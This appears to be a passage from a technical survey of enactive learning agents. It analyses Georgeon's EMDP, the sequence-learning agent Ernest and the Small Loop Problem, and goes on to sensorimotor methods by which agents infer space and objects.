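The opposite translation starts from a POMDP in which the agent receives its reward after each action. Each interaction is a triple $(a,o,r)$ of action, observation and reward, with $v(a,o,r) = r$. When the agent intends a triple, only the action in it has any effect. The enacted triple contains that action and the observation and reward that follow. The reward has to be part of the triple because a valence can depend only on the interaction. Including it gives a reinforcement learner no extra information, since the learner receives its reward anyway, but it would do so in a planning problem where the reward depends on a hidden state and the agent never sees the reward.

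Because $q$ and $p$ are separate distributions, the new state and the enacted interaction are independent once $s$ and $i$ are fixed. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, so that a step from 1E moves the agent only nine times in ten. If $q$ and $p$ each use these odds, the agent will move but receive "bump" in 9% of attempts, and stay put but receive "step" in another 9%. Making the slip part of the state avoids this mismatch, because the state then determines whether the next step will fail. The same method works for a POMDP whose observations depend on the new state.

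A larger problem is the number of interactions. Drescher's simulated infant had ten actions and about 140 binary sensors, so pairing actions with sensor readings would give $10 \times 2^{140}$ primitive interactions, or roughly $10^{43}$. If these are bare labels, two that differ in only one sensor are as unrelated as any other two. Drescher's schemas could ignore most of the sensors, but an agent that learns about whole interactions cannot. The translation is always possible for finite sets, but it is useless in practice for an agent with rich senses.

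The formula for $R$ also bears on the claim that valences are a different kind of motivation. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that machine learning systems can have an analogue of intrinsic motivation, but concedes that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation are hard to distinguish formally. Any formal distinction is hard to find here, because the same numbers are valences in one description and produce a reward function in the other.

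### What the designer encodes

Georgeon and Sakellariou anticipate part of this. They grant that their approach is "a form of discrete time decision process" in which the agent learns a policy that tends to maximise a reward function, but they argue that it differs in what the designer must encode in the agent. MDP algorithms need states that the agent can recognise directly. POMDP algorithms need a set of hidden states and a function that estimates the current one from observations, and the designer must supply both. Their own agent has neither, and no information about what its interactions mean. They insist that this change of viewpoint is "not mere jargon and rhetoric" because it affects how people develop agents.

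The reply is sound against the planning methods of Kaelbling and colleagues, which start from a complete model. It is much weaker against reinforcement learning in general, because many algorithms learn from actions, observations and rewards without a list of world states. Q-learning, for example, estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. If a designer defined the situation as the last two enacted interactions, the learner's possible policies would include the rule that earns 3.0.

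Georgeon and Sakellariou make a better point when they object to algorithms that need to know in advance how far back the relevant past extends. Someone has to decide that a memory of two interactions is enough, and whether it is depends on the corridor. With four cells, the best cycle is three steps and a turn, which earns 3.5 and requires a memory of three. Their own agent, Ernest, learns sequences without a preset length. This is an advantage over a learner with a fixed window, but it comes from the learning algorithm, not from the EMDP.

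A direct comparison does little to settle the matter because the two agents were pursuing different things. In *Investigating Enactive Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, an enactive agent and a Q-learner each searched for food in a maze of 8 by 10 cells, where 20 new units of food appeared every 200 time steps. With the shortest foresight, the enactive agent scored between 50 and 60 and the Q-learner about 20. The enactive agent's score fell as its foresight increased, because it spent its time on long sequences of interactions. The Q-learner had a reward of 5 for food cells, updated whenever food appeared. The enactive agent had a valence of 10 for a successful step and no interaction for food, so it found food only because it kept moving.

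The EMDP therefore satisfies only the weakest of the three meanings of "no predefined state space". The agent is not given $S$, but the modeller still needs $S$ to define $q$ and $p$. The designer also fixes $I$ and $v$ before the agent acts. Georgeon and Sakellariou acknowledge this and compare it to engineers choosing a robot's sensors and motors, or to evolution selecting the sensorimotor systems of animals.

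Choosing the valences requires some knowledge of the environment too. If a successful step in the three-cell corridor had a valence below 0.5, the cycle of two steps and a turn would have a negative average, and the best policy would be to face a free cell and touch it forever. In an eleven-cell corridor, a step would need a valence only a little above 0.1 to keep the agent moving. A designer who did not know the corridor's length could not be sure which of these behaviours a small positive valence would produce.

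Later versions of the model build in more assumptions. Guillermin and Georgeon acknowledge that space and time are among the presuppositions hardcoded in their system. The Spatial EMDP in *Artificial Enactive Inference in Three-Dimensional World* (Georgeon, Lurie and Robertson, 2024) places the agent's control loops in a three-dimensional Euclidean space that contains objects.

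## Ernest: an agent that learns sequences of interactions

The EMDP specifies what an agent sends and receives but not how it learns. Georgeon and Ritter had already written a learning program of this kind, called Ernest. In its first experiment, Ernest has four commands: step forward, touch the square ahead, turn left and turn right. Each command returns one bit. The valences are the same as in the corridor example: 5 for a successful step, −5 for a bump, −1 for touching a wall, 0 for touching an empty square and −1 for a turn.

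Ernest builds everything else from pairs of interactions that happened one after the other, such as "touch empty, step". Georgeon's later papers call such a pair a composite interaction. Either member of a pair can itself be a pair, so a composite interaction can grow to any length. Ernest stores two numbers with each one: its weight, which is how often the sequence has occurred, and its valence, which is the sum of the valences of its parts. For example, "turn, touch empty, step" has a valence of −1 + 0 + 5 = 4. Unlike Drescher's three-part schemas, a pair has no separate place for a perception.

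### How Ernest chooses

At each decision Ernest has a context, a short list of interactions that it has just completed. Every stored pair whose first member is in the context becomes active and proposes its second member. The strength of the proposal is the pair's weight times the valence of what it proposes. Ernest then adds up the proposals for each command and tries the command with the highest total:

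$$P(k) = \sum_{c \in C} \; \sum_{e \in k} w(c,e)\,v(e)$$

Here $C$ is the context, $e$ runs over the possible outcomes of command $k$, and $w(c,e)$ is the weight of the pair $(c,e)$, or 0 if the pair has never occurred. A learned sequence can take the place of $k$, and its outcomes are then success and failure. A basic command that nothing proposes gets a total of 0.

Georgeon and Ritter follow one run. Ernest touched an empty square at decision 54 and stepped forward at decision 55, so the context for decision 56 contained "step" and "touch empty, step". All the active pairs had a weight of 1. One proposed stepping with a strength of 1 × 5 = 5, because a step had once succeeded in this context. Another proposed it with a strength of 1 × (−5) = −5, because a step had also once ended in a bump, so the total for stepping was 0. Turning got −1 twice, for a total of −2, and touching got the default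 of 0. Ernest picked at random between stepping and touching, stepped, and bumped into a wall. The bump raised the weight of the pair that had proposed stepping with a strength of −5.

The sum over outcomes builds into Ernest the fact that "step" and "bump" result from the same command. A strictly radical interactionist agent would have to learn this.

Ernest also does not divide its totals by the number of trials, so they are not expected values. Suppose that, in the same context, it has turned ten times at −1 each and tried to step once, bumping into a wall for −5. The totals are −10 for turning and −5 for stepping, so it tries to step again, although turning has a better average value. Likewise, a sequence worth 4 that has occurred six times scores 24 and beats one worth 10 that has occurred once. Ernest then repeats the familiar sequence, which raises its weight further. A Q-learner avoids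 this particular problem because it estimates the size of the long-run reward, not how often it has collected it.

The formula does not account for anything after the proposed interaction, and unlike many reinforcement learners, Ernest does not pass rewards back to earlier choices. It can accept a small loss for a later gain only because the proposed interaction can be a whole sequence. The sequence "turn, touch empty, step" begins with a loss but is worth 4, so Ernest may choose it and turn despite the loss.

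Ernest can try a sequence as a single unit only after it has met the sequence a set number of times. Georgeon and Ritter set this number, the regularity threshold, to 4. Until a sequence reaches the threshold, Ernest transfers any proposal for it to the sequence's first member if the valence is positive, and drops the proposal otherwise. Ernest therefore tends to start promising sequences one interaction at a time, which gives it practice at them.

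### Interrupting a sequence

When Ernest tries a sequence, it carries out the parts in order without making a new decision between them. After each part, it compares the outcome with the one in the sequence. If they differ, it stops the sequence and chooses again.

At decision 72 of the same run, Ernest first tried "touch empty, step" as a unit. It touched a wall and stopped without stepping, so it lost 1 point instead of the 5 it would have lost by bumping into the wall. Ernest recorded −1 as the valence of failing at this sequence. A sequence can fail at different points with different valences, so after each later failure Ernest averages the recorded valence with that of the latest failure and stores the result.

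The sequence "touch empty, step" is safer than stepping alone because it is interrupted if Ernest touches a wall. If there is a wall ahead half the time, stepping yields 5 or −5 and averages 0, while the sequence yields 5 or −1 and averages 2. With five successes and five failures of each on record in the current context, stepping would total 25 − 25 = 0 and the sequence 25 − 5 = 20. Ernest would therefore touch first, although no rule in the program links walls to bumps.

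### Why memory does not explode

After each decision, Ernest stores or strengthens pairs in two ways. It joins every item in the context to the interaction it has just enacted. It also takes the last two enacted interactions as a pair and joins every item in the previous context to that pair. If $S_n$ is the number of items in the context after decision $n$, the number of pairs stored or strengthened at that decision is

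$$L_n = S_{n-1} + S_{n-2}$$

A failed sequence adds a further $S_{n-1}$, because Ernest records both the attempt that failed and the part it did carry out.

Now suppose that everything Ernest had just stored or strengthened went into the next context. Then $S_n = L_n$, and the formula becomes

$$L_n = L_{n-1} + L_{n-2}$$

This is the rule for the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...), which grows exponentially. If the first two decisions stored one pair each, the 72nd would involve about 500 trillion pairs.

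Ernest prevents this by admitting only a few of these items to the context: the interaction it has just enacted, the second member of that interaction if it is a sequence, and any other completed sequence that has reached the threshold. Sequences that have occurred only once or twice stay in memory but cannot yet become parts of larger ones. In the experiments, Ernest learned between 0 and 10 new pairs per decision, so memory grew roughly in proportion to time. Georgeon and Ritter suggest deleting unused pairs to keep its size constant, but Ernest does not do this.

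The context also plays the role of a state in an MDP. At decision 84 it held four items, which together covered the last six interactions. Ernest treats two histories alike if they produce the same context, and as more sequences reach the threshold, it begins to distinguish histories it had treated alike. Experience therefore shapes how Ernest groups histories as well as how it behaves, which is claim (b) in full.

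### A hundred runs on a loop

The first test was a loop of eight cells around a single wall. Its designer can list 32 combinations of cell and heading, but Ernest could distinguish at most eight, because the loop is the same from each of its four sides. The best cycle is two steps and a turn, as in the corridor, and yields 3.00 per interaction.

Georgeon and Ritter ran Ernest 100 times, cleared its memory between runs, and stopped each run once Ernest kept repeating one sequence. Ernest circled the whole loop in 86 runs and found the best cycle in 22 of these. In the other 14 runs, it stayed in one part of the loop.

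| Runs | Valence of the repeated sequence | Interactions in it | Average per interaction | Mean decisions before it settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 9 | 3 | 3.00 | 50 |
| 22 | 9 | 4 | 2.25 | 79 |
| 8 | 8 or 9 | 4 or 5 | 1.80 to 2.00 | 69 to 75 |
| 16 | 8 | 5 | 1.60 | 62 |
| 18 | 8 | 6 | 1.33 | 84 |
| 14 (part of the loop) | 2 to 7 | 3 to 8 | 0.40 to 1.40 | 61 to 116 |

The mean over all runs was 1.92 per interaction, which Ernest reached after 72 decisions on average. Without learning, the average was −0.93, close to the −0.90 that choosing among the four commands at random yields in this loop in the long run. When Ernest could learn pairs of basic interactions but not larger sequences, the average was −0.38. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining sequences into larger ones.

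This is good evidence that the learning works, but the task is easy. A programmer who knew the loop could write the rule "touch; step if the square is empty, otherwise turn right", which earns 1.33. The run that Georgeon and Ritter describe in detail ended with this behaviour. Ernest came across "touch empty, step" at decision 47, had it working by decision 74, and from decision 87 repeated a cycle of six interactions. It could not check whether a better cycle existed. If left running, it would have stored two repetitions of the cycle as one sequence, then four. Georgeon and Ritter count this tendency to settle early among the program's main weaknesses and suggest adding a form of boredom.

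Adding up valences may contribute to a bias toward longer sequences. If two sequences have equal weight, one with a total valence of 8 over six interactions outscores one with a total of 4 over two, although the shorter one has a higher average valence per interaction. Discounting later valences or dividing the total by the sequence's length would correct this bias, but Ernest does neither.

### Touching as perception

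The program handles touching like any other command, not as sensing, and Ernest learns nothing from a touch except which interaction has occurred. Yet in most runs it learned to touch before it stepped. Georgeon and Ritter argue that perception has emerged here from activity, since touching and moving initially differed only in valence. The IDEAL Course's *Demonstrating the emergence of perception and action from interaction* explains that the agent uses slightly unpleasant interactions to identify the contexts in which a very pleasant one is safe.

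The designer did much to make this possible by supplying a touch command that reveals what a step would do and giving it only a small penalty. Accepting a penalty for information is not unique to enactive agents. An ideal POMDP planner in the corridor would also touch before its second step, because doing so gains half a point on average. Unlike the planner, Ernest learns the habit without a list of states or probabilities over them. But it learns touching as a fixed part of a routine, and may keep touching when its history already shows what is ahead. The 22 best runs ended in a cycle of steps and a turn, with no touches. The next 22 ended in the same cycle plus one touch of an empty square, which earned nothing.

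The second environment was a longer, winding route. Ernest could now also touch the squares to its left and right. It gained 10 points for a successful step, lost 10 for a bump, and lost 5 for a turn that left it facing a wall. In the run that Georgeon and Ritter report, Ernest stopped bumping into walls after decision 67. By about decision 130 it had a more elaborate routine. When it touched a wall ahead, it touched the square to its left. If that was also a wall, it touched the square to its right, and if that was empty, it turned right. It finished its first tour of the route at decision 171 and its second at decision 205.

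Here a touch guides a turn as well as a step, so it is easier to distinguish informative interactions with small penalties from interactions with large ones. There is less evidence than for the loop, though, with only one printed run and some videos. Georgeon and Ritter add that observers could read enjoyment, pain and hope into Ernest's behaviour, but this is evidence about observers more than about Ernest.

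Georgeon and Sakellariou tried the same algorithm in an open space. They gave the agent two simple eyes modelled on those of the horseshoe crab, which respond to change. Each eye registered only whether a target had appeared, come closer, been reached or disappeared. Targets appearing or coming closer had positive value for the agent, and losing them had negative value. In one run the agent learned to walk past the target until it was out of view, make a U-turn, and line itself up with the target. In other runs it approached diagonally, in a staircase pattern. In the printed run, the agent took 62 decisions to reach the first target. The experimenters added a second target at decision 75, and the agent reached it at decision 88.

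They also propose judging such agents by qualities of behaviour instead of task performance. Ernest meets two of their criteria, which are that the agent should accept small losses for larger gains and that different runs should produce different habits. The second is rather lenient, because a learner that often gets stuck in different poor routines also satisfies it. A more serious fault is that the open-space agent gave up on a target once a wall hid it, because its sequences contained nothing that represented an object in a place.

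### A comparison with Q-learning

Rafik Hadfi's *Investigating Enactive Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2018) tested a version of this algorithm against Q-learning in the search for food described earlier. The enactive agent could step and turn but not touch. Its valences were 10 for a step, −1 for a failed step and −0.3 for a turn. It multiplied the valence of a proposed interaction by the probability that the interaction would occur, whereas Ernest uses a raw count instead of a probability. The Q-learner received 0.04 for an empty cell and −9 for an obstacle, in addition to its reward for food. Each trial lasted 1,000 time steps.

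Hadfi varied how far ahead each agent could look. For the Q-learner, this was the radius within which it could use the maze's cells. For the enactive agent, it was the maximum sequence length. The enactive agent's lead came at a setting of 2. As this maximum rose towards 20, the agent's score fell and it became stuck in small areas. Making half its choices random raised its score. Hadfi expected the problem to become intractable with many more than four basic interactions.

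The early advantage is hard to interpret. A radius of two cells and a sequence of two interactions are different restrictions, and Hadfi equates them because the enactive agent mostly steps. The agents also have different objectives. In a row of four free cells, the enactive agent can take three steps, turn twice to face the other way, and repeat. This averages 5.88 points per interaction, whether or not any food is left in the row. The Q-learner would gain almost nothing there once it had eaten the food.

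A preference for walking substitutes fairly well for a preference for food when food keeps appearing all over a maze. Longer sequences may have made the agent better at walking and worse at coming across food. If so, a falling food score would not show that the agent was failing by its own standard. The experiment does show that sequence length is a practical limit. Its comparison of two kinds of learning is mainly of historical interest, and Q-learning of this sort was already a basic method in 2018.

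### The Small Loop Problem

In March 2012, Georgeon invited other researchers to build an agent for a slightly harder loop (*The Small Loop Problem*, Georgeon, 2012). *The Small Loop Challenge*, from LIRIS, the computer science laboratory in Lyon where Georgeon then worked, gives the details. The agent can step, turn left or right, and touch ahead, left or right. Each attempt returns one bit, and there are ten interactions. Typical valences are 5 for a step, −10 for a bump, −3 for a turn, −1 for touching an empty square and −2 for touching a wall.

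The agent's program must not contain the meaning of any interaction or assume particular valences. If someone swapped the labels "touch wall ahead" and "turn left", the agent should end up behaving the same way. These requirements are a strict form of claim (a), because they rule out hints about the world as well as a list of states.

The loop has twelve cells and six corners. Five corners bend one way and the sixth bends the other. A lap without touching takes 12 steps and 6 turns, which earns 60 − 18 = 42 points, or 2.33 per interaction. An agent that touched ahead before every step and at every corner would touch 12 empty squares and 6 walls, and lose 24 points. It would average only 0.5 points per interaction, even if it always knew which way to turn. LIRIS asks for an agent that learns to stop touching along the long sides, where stepping is safe.

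To do without touching, an agent would need to remember at least ten interactions. Going round in either direction, it meets two sides of three steps each, followed by one of two steps. Suppose it has just completed a three-step side, turned, and taken two more steps. It may be on the second long side, where it should step again, or on the short side, where there is a wall ahead. The last nine interactions are the same in both cases, and only the one before them differs. With one touch, which loses 1 or 2 points, the agent could find out whether there is a wall. A good solution would touch there but not in the many places where a shorter memory is enough.

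Ernest did not manage this. According to LIRIS, it learned to touch ahead before stepping and to touch the side before turning, but it became confused at the corner that bends the other way. LIRIS calls the full problem "yet an unsolved challenge" and says a solution must combine learning sequences with learning spatial regularities. For example, an agent that feels a wall on its left will bump into it if it turns left and steps.

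The loop does not strictly require spatial knowledge, because a learner that remembered ten interactions could go round it perfectly. But spatial knowledge would make learning more efficient. Ernest has to learn what a wall on the left implies separately for each sequence in which it matters, whereas an agent with some notion of place could learn this once and apply it everywhere. Georgeon and Ritter had found a similar weakness in Ernest with their first loop. When they removed the wall in the middle, Ernest had more room to move but became less likely to find a continuous circuit.

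The challenge also has no score above which the problem counts as solved. LIRIS asks for "smart" organisation of behaviour and gives examples. Georgeon and Marshall (2013) proposed a different kind of criterion in *Demonstrating sensemaking emergence in artificial agents*. They argued that an agent makes sense of its world if it exploits regularities to satisfy its motivation as if it partly understood what lay behind them, and on this basis they credited an existing agent with rudimentary sensemaking. The criterion depends on how an observer interprets the agent's behaviour, so the hand-written rule for the first loop could satisfy an observer who did not know it was written by hand.

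### Later work

Georgeon soon added a spatial memory to Ernest. *Ernest 11.2 in the Small Loop Problem* (Georgeon, 2012) shows a version that recorded touches, moves, bumps and turns in this memory alongside the sequences. Much of the later research continued in this direction. Georgeon's staff page at Lyon Catholic University (UCLy, *Olivier Georgeon*) lists a "spatio-temporal schema mechanism" for robots and a method for locating moving affordances, both presented in 2025.

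Xue, Lallement and Morelli (2024) tested a new constructivist learner on the Small Loop Problem in *Sense-making and knowledge construction via constructivist learning paradigm*. Xue had written a doctoral thesis on such agents under Georgeon. The three researchers report that their agent learned to avoid unfavourable interactions, and that it learned goals and adapted to changing environments better than models based on reinforcement learning. This comparison is more direct than Hadfi's, but it uses a problem that Georgeon designed to show the strengths of this approach.

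Fournier, Quinton and colleagues (2025), in *Online Sensorimotor Sequence‑based Learning Using Prediction Trees*, kept the step-by-step learning of sequences but focused on prediction. Their program receives no external reward and builds a tree of predictive sequences as it interacts with a world inspired by the video game Tetris. They found that the program represented this world compactly and accurately. This suggests that sequences can be useful without valences, though it does not show how an agent should choose among them.

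These environments are still small. Even on Georgeon and Ritter's second route, Ernest stored several hundred pairs per run, and they thought it would have to forget or merge some pairs in larger environments. Learners of this kind remain largely untested at scale.

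## How an agent can find out about space and objects

Ernest had no notion of place, so it had to learn anew for each sequence what a wall on its left implies. An agent could acquire a notion of place by inferring from its movements and sensations that it is in a space. Alternatively, its designer could build in some spatial structure and leave the agent to learn what objects are there. The first approach requires fewer assumptions, but researchers have mainly used it to recover the position of a sensor. Georgeon and his collaborators have mostly concentrated on objects.

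There is also a philosophical reason not to start from space. Lenay and Steiner (2010), in *Beyond the internalist externalist debate*, argue that anyone who takes physical space for granted must explain how a subject in one place can perceive an object in another, and they consider such problems impossible to solve. Robots with maps work without a solution, but their designers specified in advance the space that the map represents.

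### Changes that an agent can cancel

In the late nineteenth century, the mathematician Henri Poincaré proposed that an agent that knows nothing about space can still recognise spatial changes, because they are the ones it can cancel by moving. If a cup slides to the left, a viewer can restore the old view by moving the same distance to the left, but no movement will restore it if the cup changes colour. In *Discovering space*, Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018) add that this explains why we experience ourselves as sharing a space with objects, since a movement by us or by the object can produce the same sensory change.

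Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is There Something Out There?*, used the idea to count the dimensions of space. Let the sensory input be $S = \varphi(M,E)$, where $M$ is the motor command and $E$ is the configuration of the environment. For small changes,

$$dS = \frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial M}\,dM + \frac{\partial \varphi}{\partial E}\,dE$$

The sensory changes that occur when only the body moves form a linear space, whose dimension we can call $p$. Let $e$ be the dimension when only the environment moves, and $b$ the dimension when both do. If the two kinds of change had nothing in common, $b$ would equal $p + e$. Any shortfall measures their overlap:

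$$d = p + e - b$$

A sensory change in the overlap can come from either side, so the agent can cancel it.

For example, suppose an eye slides along a rail and can widen or narrow its pupil. Two lamps slide independently along the same rail. What the eye receives depends on three quantities: its distance from each lamp and the width of its pupil. Moving the eye forward changes them by $(-1,-1,0)$ and widening the pupil by $(0,0,1)$, so $p = 2$. Moving the lamps changes them by $(1,0,0)$ or $(0,1,0)$, so $e = 2$. The four changes together span only three dimensions, so $b = 3$ and $d = 2 + 2 - 3 = 1$, which matches the one dimension of the rail. The shared direction is $(1,1,0)$, in which both lamps move away together and the eye can follow them. The counts would be the same if the agent instead had fifty photocells with scrambled wiring, as long as their readings determined the three quantities.

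By this test, the three-cell corridor has no space. Only the agent moves in it, so $e = 0$, $b = p$ and $d = 0$.

In *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues applied a more robust version of the method to the head of a simulated rat. The head had two eyes with 40 light-sensitive cells each, two ears and eight whiskers. The algorithm sent 300 motor signals and received 300 sensory signals, both randomly mixed. The motor signals controlled 16 variables: six for the position and orientation of the head, and five for each eye. An eye's pupil and eyelids affect only the amount of light that enters it, so together they count as one variable, which leaves 14 effective variables.

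The algorithm first moved the head at random while the surroundings stayed still, and found 14 dimensions of sensory change. It then kept its motor signals constant while nine lamps moved, and found 27 dimensions, three for each lamp. Together the two sets spanned 35 dimensions, so they shared $14 + 27 - 35 = 6$. This is the correct number for rigid movement in three-dimensional space, which has three translations and three rotations. The algorithm also computed motor commands that moved the whole head rigidly, whereas the random commands had moved the head, eyes and eyelids without coordination.

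The rat's algorithm had to infer that space has three dimensions, which O'Regan and Noë's engineers already knew. The result is the same for any sensor wiring that loses no information.

The test can also count too many dimensions. If the two lamps on the rail could brighten and dim together, the eye could cancel the change with its pupil. Then $e$ would be 3 and $b$ would still be 3, so the agent would find two dimensions on a rail that has one. The rat's lamps moved but did not dim. If they could also dim together, the rat's count would rise from 6 to 7. Philipona and colleagues planned to tell translations from rotations by checking whether the order of two movements matters, but this would not help on the rail. Sliding and dimming give the same result in either order, as two translations do, so the agent would appear to live in a plane.

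Whether this is a mistake depends on what space is. *Space as an invention of biological organisms* argues that spatial notions require only cancellable changes, not a real physical space. On that view, brightness is a dimension of space for this agent. Laflaquière and colleagues say that their criterion holds for the motor abilities that animals and robots usually have, but having a pupil is common.

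### From a count to a map

The number of dimensions does not tell an agent which positions are close to each other. To recover this, Laflaquière and colleagues simulated an arm in a plane, with a fixed base, three segments of length 1 and four joints. At its tip was a small retina with six light receptors. The retina has three degrees of freedom, two for position and one for orientation, so the arm can usually hold it in the same place with many different joint settings. The agent groups together all settings that produce the same input whatever the state of the environment:

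$$\mathcal{M}_i = \{\, m_j : \varphi_e(m_j) = \varphi_e(m_i) \text{ for all } e \,\}$$

Laflaquière and colleagues call such a group a point of view. In a related 2018 paper, *Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants*, they found that the points of view of a similar arm form a plane combined with a circle, where the plane corresponds to the retina's position and the circle to its orientation. But points of view can differ in ways that are unrelated to space, such as the sensitivity of a receptor, so the agent still has to find out which changes it can use to cancel something.

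In *Discovering space*, the environment was an object made of ten points of light. The object moved to each of roughly 4,000 positions on a grid, most of them too far for the arm to follow. Between moves, the lights sometimes changed arrangement at random, and no movement by the agent could cancel that change. The agent found a cancelling movement for 648 positions. All of these movements kept the retina at the same angle, because the object never rotated.

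The agent then made a map of these 648 points of view, using differences in joint angles as distances. The map placed neighbouring points of view next to each other, but it formed a curved tube instead of the correct flat sheet, because equal movements of the retina can require very different changes in the joint angles.

The agent corrected the distances by using the object's movements to compare lengths. It can cancel the same movement of the object from many starting positions, so all the resulting changes of arm position should count as equally long. The program replaced their different lengths with the average, redrew the map and repeated this ten times. The flat map then matched the real positions apart from a uniform stretch or slant. Following the shortest paths on the map had moved the retina in curves before the correction, but now moved it in nearly straight lines.

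However, the agent never had to search for a cancelling movement by comparing sensations, because the program calculated each one from the arm's geometry and the object's actual displacement. Laflaquière and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to define the structure an agent should look for. Their results show that the right data contain a map of space, but not that an agent could collect those data by itself.

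Two later papers use prediction instead. In *Unsupervised Emergence of Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction* (2018) and its successor, *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction* (2019), a neural network learns to predict what the agent will sense after it moves. Although the network is not trained on positions, its internal representation of motor commands comes to reflect the structure of space. This is a more plausible way for an agent to learn, because an agent needs to predict its sensations anyway.

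### What an agent needs in order to infer space

To separate $p$ from $e$, the agent must know when it is acting and which command it has sent. It also needs surroundings that stay still while it moves. If the lamps on the rail drifted while the eye was exploring, the agent would measure $p = 3$ instead of 2 and find $3 + 2 - 3 = 2$ dimensions. The requirement is stricter for the arm's measuring rod, because the object must stay still while the agent tries to cancel its movement from many positions.

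Poor sensors cause a different error. With a single photocell, no set of sensory changes can have more than one dimension, so $p$, $e$ and $b$ are all 1 and the agent finds one dimension whether it is on a rail or in a room. The agent in *Learning abstract perceptual notions* (2019) has just one photoreceptor, which it moves with a muscle. Such an agent can compensate by scanning, but then its surroundings must stay still for the whole scan.

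The body also limits what the agent can discover. Laflaquière and colleagues note that if their object moved in depth, the arm could not follow it out of the plane. The agent would treat the movement much like a change of colour and still build a two-dimensional map.

These assumptions do not include a list of states. When an agent groups joint settings by their sensory effects, it constructs a set of positions from experience, so claim (b) holds for one part of its situation. But a position is not an MDP state, because what happens next also depends on what is there, which the map leaves out.

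### Objects as conditions for success

Philipona and colleagues say their ultimate goal is to extract objects from an unknown body's signals. Hemion (2016), in *Discovering Latent States for Model Learning*, suggests how to begin without a map. A model of what a cup looks like predicts well only while the cup is there, so the agent can treat an object as a condition under which some predictions hold. If the same motor setting produces different sensations at different times, something outside the agent must have changed. Hemion's program records which sensorimotor states follow one another and looks for densely connected groups, each of which may correspond to such a condition. This resembles Drescher's synthetic items.

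Other designs build in a lot of geometry. In *Learning Geometric Representations of Objects via Interaction* (2023), the agent moves by translations in a Euclidean space, and an object changes position only if the agent's path meets it. *Neural Fields as World Models* (2026) preserves the layout of the visual input inside the network. It argues that objects in other learned models can "teleport" from one part of the representation to another between time steps. When the layout is preserved, the predicted motion of a ball follows a path through the representation.

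Simon Gay and several colleagues have developed a method that needs less geometry than these. *Autonomous object modeling based on affordances* describes it for a simulated agent and a robot. The agent learns a signature for each interaction, which encodes the smallest arrangement of surroundings that makes the interaction possible. In *An Affordance-Based Intersubjectivity Mechanism to Infer the Behaviour of Other Agents*, Gay, Suro and colleagues (2023) define the signature of interaction $i$ as a function

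$$S_i : \mathcal{P}(I) \to [-1,1]$$

where $\mathcal{P}(I)$ contains every possible set of interactions. An attempt now returns a set $E_t$ of enacted interactions instead of just one. A value of 1 for $S_i(E_t)$ means that $i$ is certain to succeed next, and −1 that it is certain to fail. In the corridor, the signature of "step" would approach 1 after "touch empty" and −1 after "touch wall" or "bump". After a successful step it would stay in between, since there may or may not be a wall ahead.

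Gay and colleagues tested this on a simulated shark in a grid world with walls, algae and fish. The shark has six primary interactions: moving forward, bumping, turning left, turning right, eating and sliding over something soft. It also has 2,025 visual interactions, each combining one of the five primary interactions that involve movement or change with one of three colours in one of $15 \times 9$ places. A signature consists of artificial neurons with a weight for each interaction. This avoids the rapid growth in the number of interactions that makes a plain EMDP impractical with rich senses.

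Within 5,000 steps, the shark learned that it bumps when green is directly ahead and can slide when red is. Learning to eat took about 50,000 steps because a fish may swim away before the shark reaches it. To the shark, a wall is anything that makes it bump and an alga is anything it can slide over.

The shark can also combine signatures to detect things further away. Sliding requires red directly ahead. "Moving forward and seeing red directly ahead" is also an interaction, and its signature requires red two cells ahead. From the two signatures, the shark can work out that red two cells ahead will let it slide after one step forward. By repeating this, it finds a sequence of movements that leads to each thing in view. Its spatial memory records the first movement $j$ of the shortest such sequence and the sequence's length $d$. Because $d$ counts movements, it isn't a Euclidean distance. A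 cell just behind the shark is further away than one just in front, because the shark has to turn twice to reach it.

The memory affects decisions through the utility of each interaction:

$$u_i = \nu_i + \beta \sum_{(a,j,d) \in M_t,\; j = i} \nu_a\, f(d)$$

Here $\nu_i$ is the valence of $i$, and the sum covers all remembered things that $i$ would bring closer. Each thing adds the valence $\nu_a$ of the interaction it affords, with less weight the further away the thing is. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and $f$ halves with each interaction, so $f(3) = 1/8$. Eating has a valence of 50, moving forward 2 and turning −3. If reaching a fish takes three interactions, the first of them a left turn, turning left has a utility of $-3 + 50/8 = 3.25$, so the shark turns left even though moving forward has a higher valence. The shark can also keep pursuing things it no longer sees, which Ernest in the open space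 could not do.

The shark can use the same memory to learn what attracts a fish. It simulates moving to the fish's position to estimate how far the fish is from each wall and alga. If the fish keeps getting closer to algae, the shark raises its estimate of how much algae are worth to the fish.

*Interacting with Other Agents Without a-priori Knowledge* (Gay, Suro and Jamont, 2025) added prediction. In its example, a shark hunts a fish that swims as fast as it does. When the shark always headed for the fish's current position, it could not catch the fish until the fish stopped at an alga. With prediction, the shark headed for a point on the fish's likely path, lost sight of the fish on the way and ate it at step 6.

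This example relies on more prior knowledge than the title suggests. Gay and colleagues gave the shark signatures from earlier experiments, along with the correct values that walls and algae have for the fish. They also replaced the learned spatial memory with a hand-written program, as they had in 2023, so the example tests only the prediction mechanism. The evidence that an agent can learn the spatial memory comes from Gay and colleagues' 2016 work. The designers also divide the visual field into 135 places, much as Drescher did, although they don't tell the agent which ones are neighbours.

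Gay, Suro and Jamont identify two limits of the approach. The shark could not learn that algae attract fish if it had no way to interact with algae. It can do so by sliding, even though sliding has no value to it. Its predictions also rely on other agents making decisions much as it does.

### The spatial enactive Markov decision process

In an EMDP, an interaction succeeds or fails, but the model does not record where. In 2024, Georgeon and colleagues published a spatial version (SEMDP) that adds a location in Euclidean space. One of their aims was to keep inference manageable as the environment becomes more complex. A common space should help, because an agent that has located an obstacle from one side does not need to discover it again from the other.

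Their paper includes a proof-of-concept experiment, but the 2022 forerunner shows more clearly how such an agent works. In it, Georgeon and colleagues used the small wheeled robot from the EMDP section. The software sends spatial information with each command and receives spatial information with each outcome. The robot's displacements vary by about 20%, and it can't measure this variation. Its echo sensor measures distance to within 2 millimetres but can't detect where in a 70-degree cone the echo came from.

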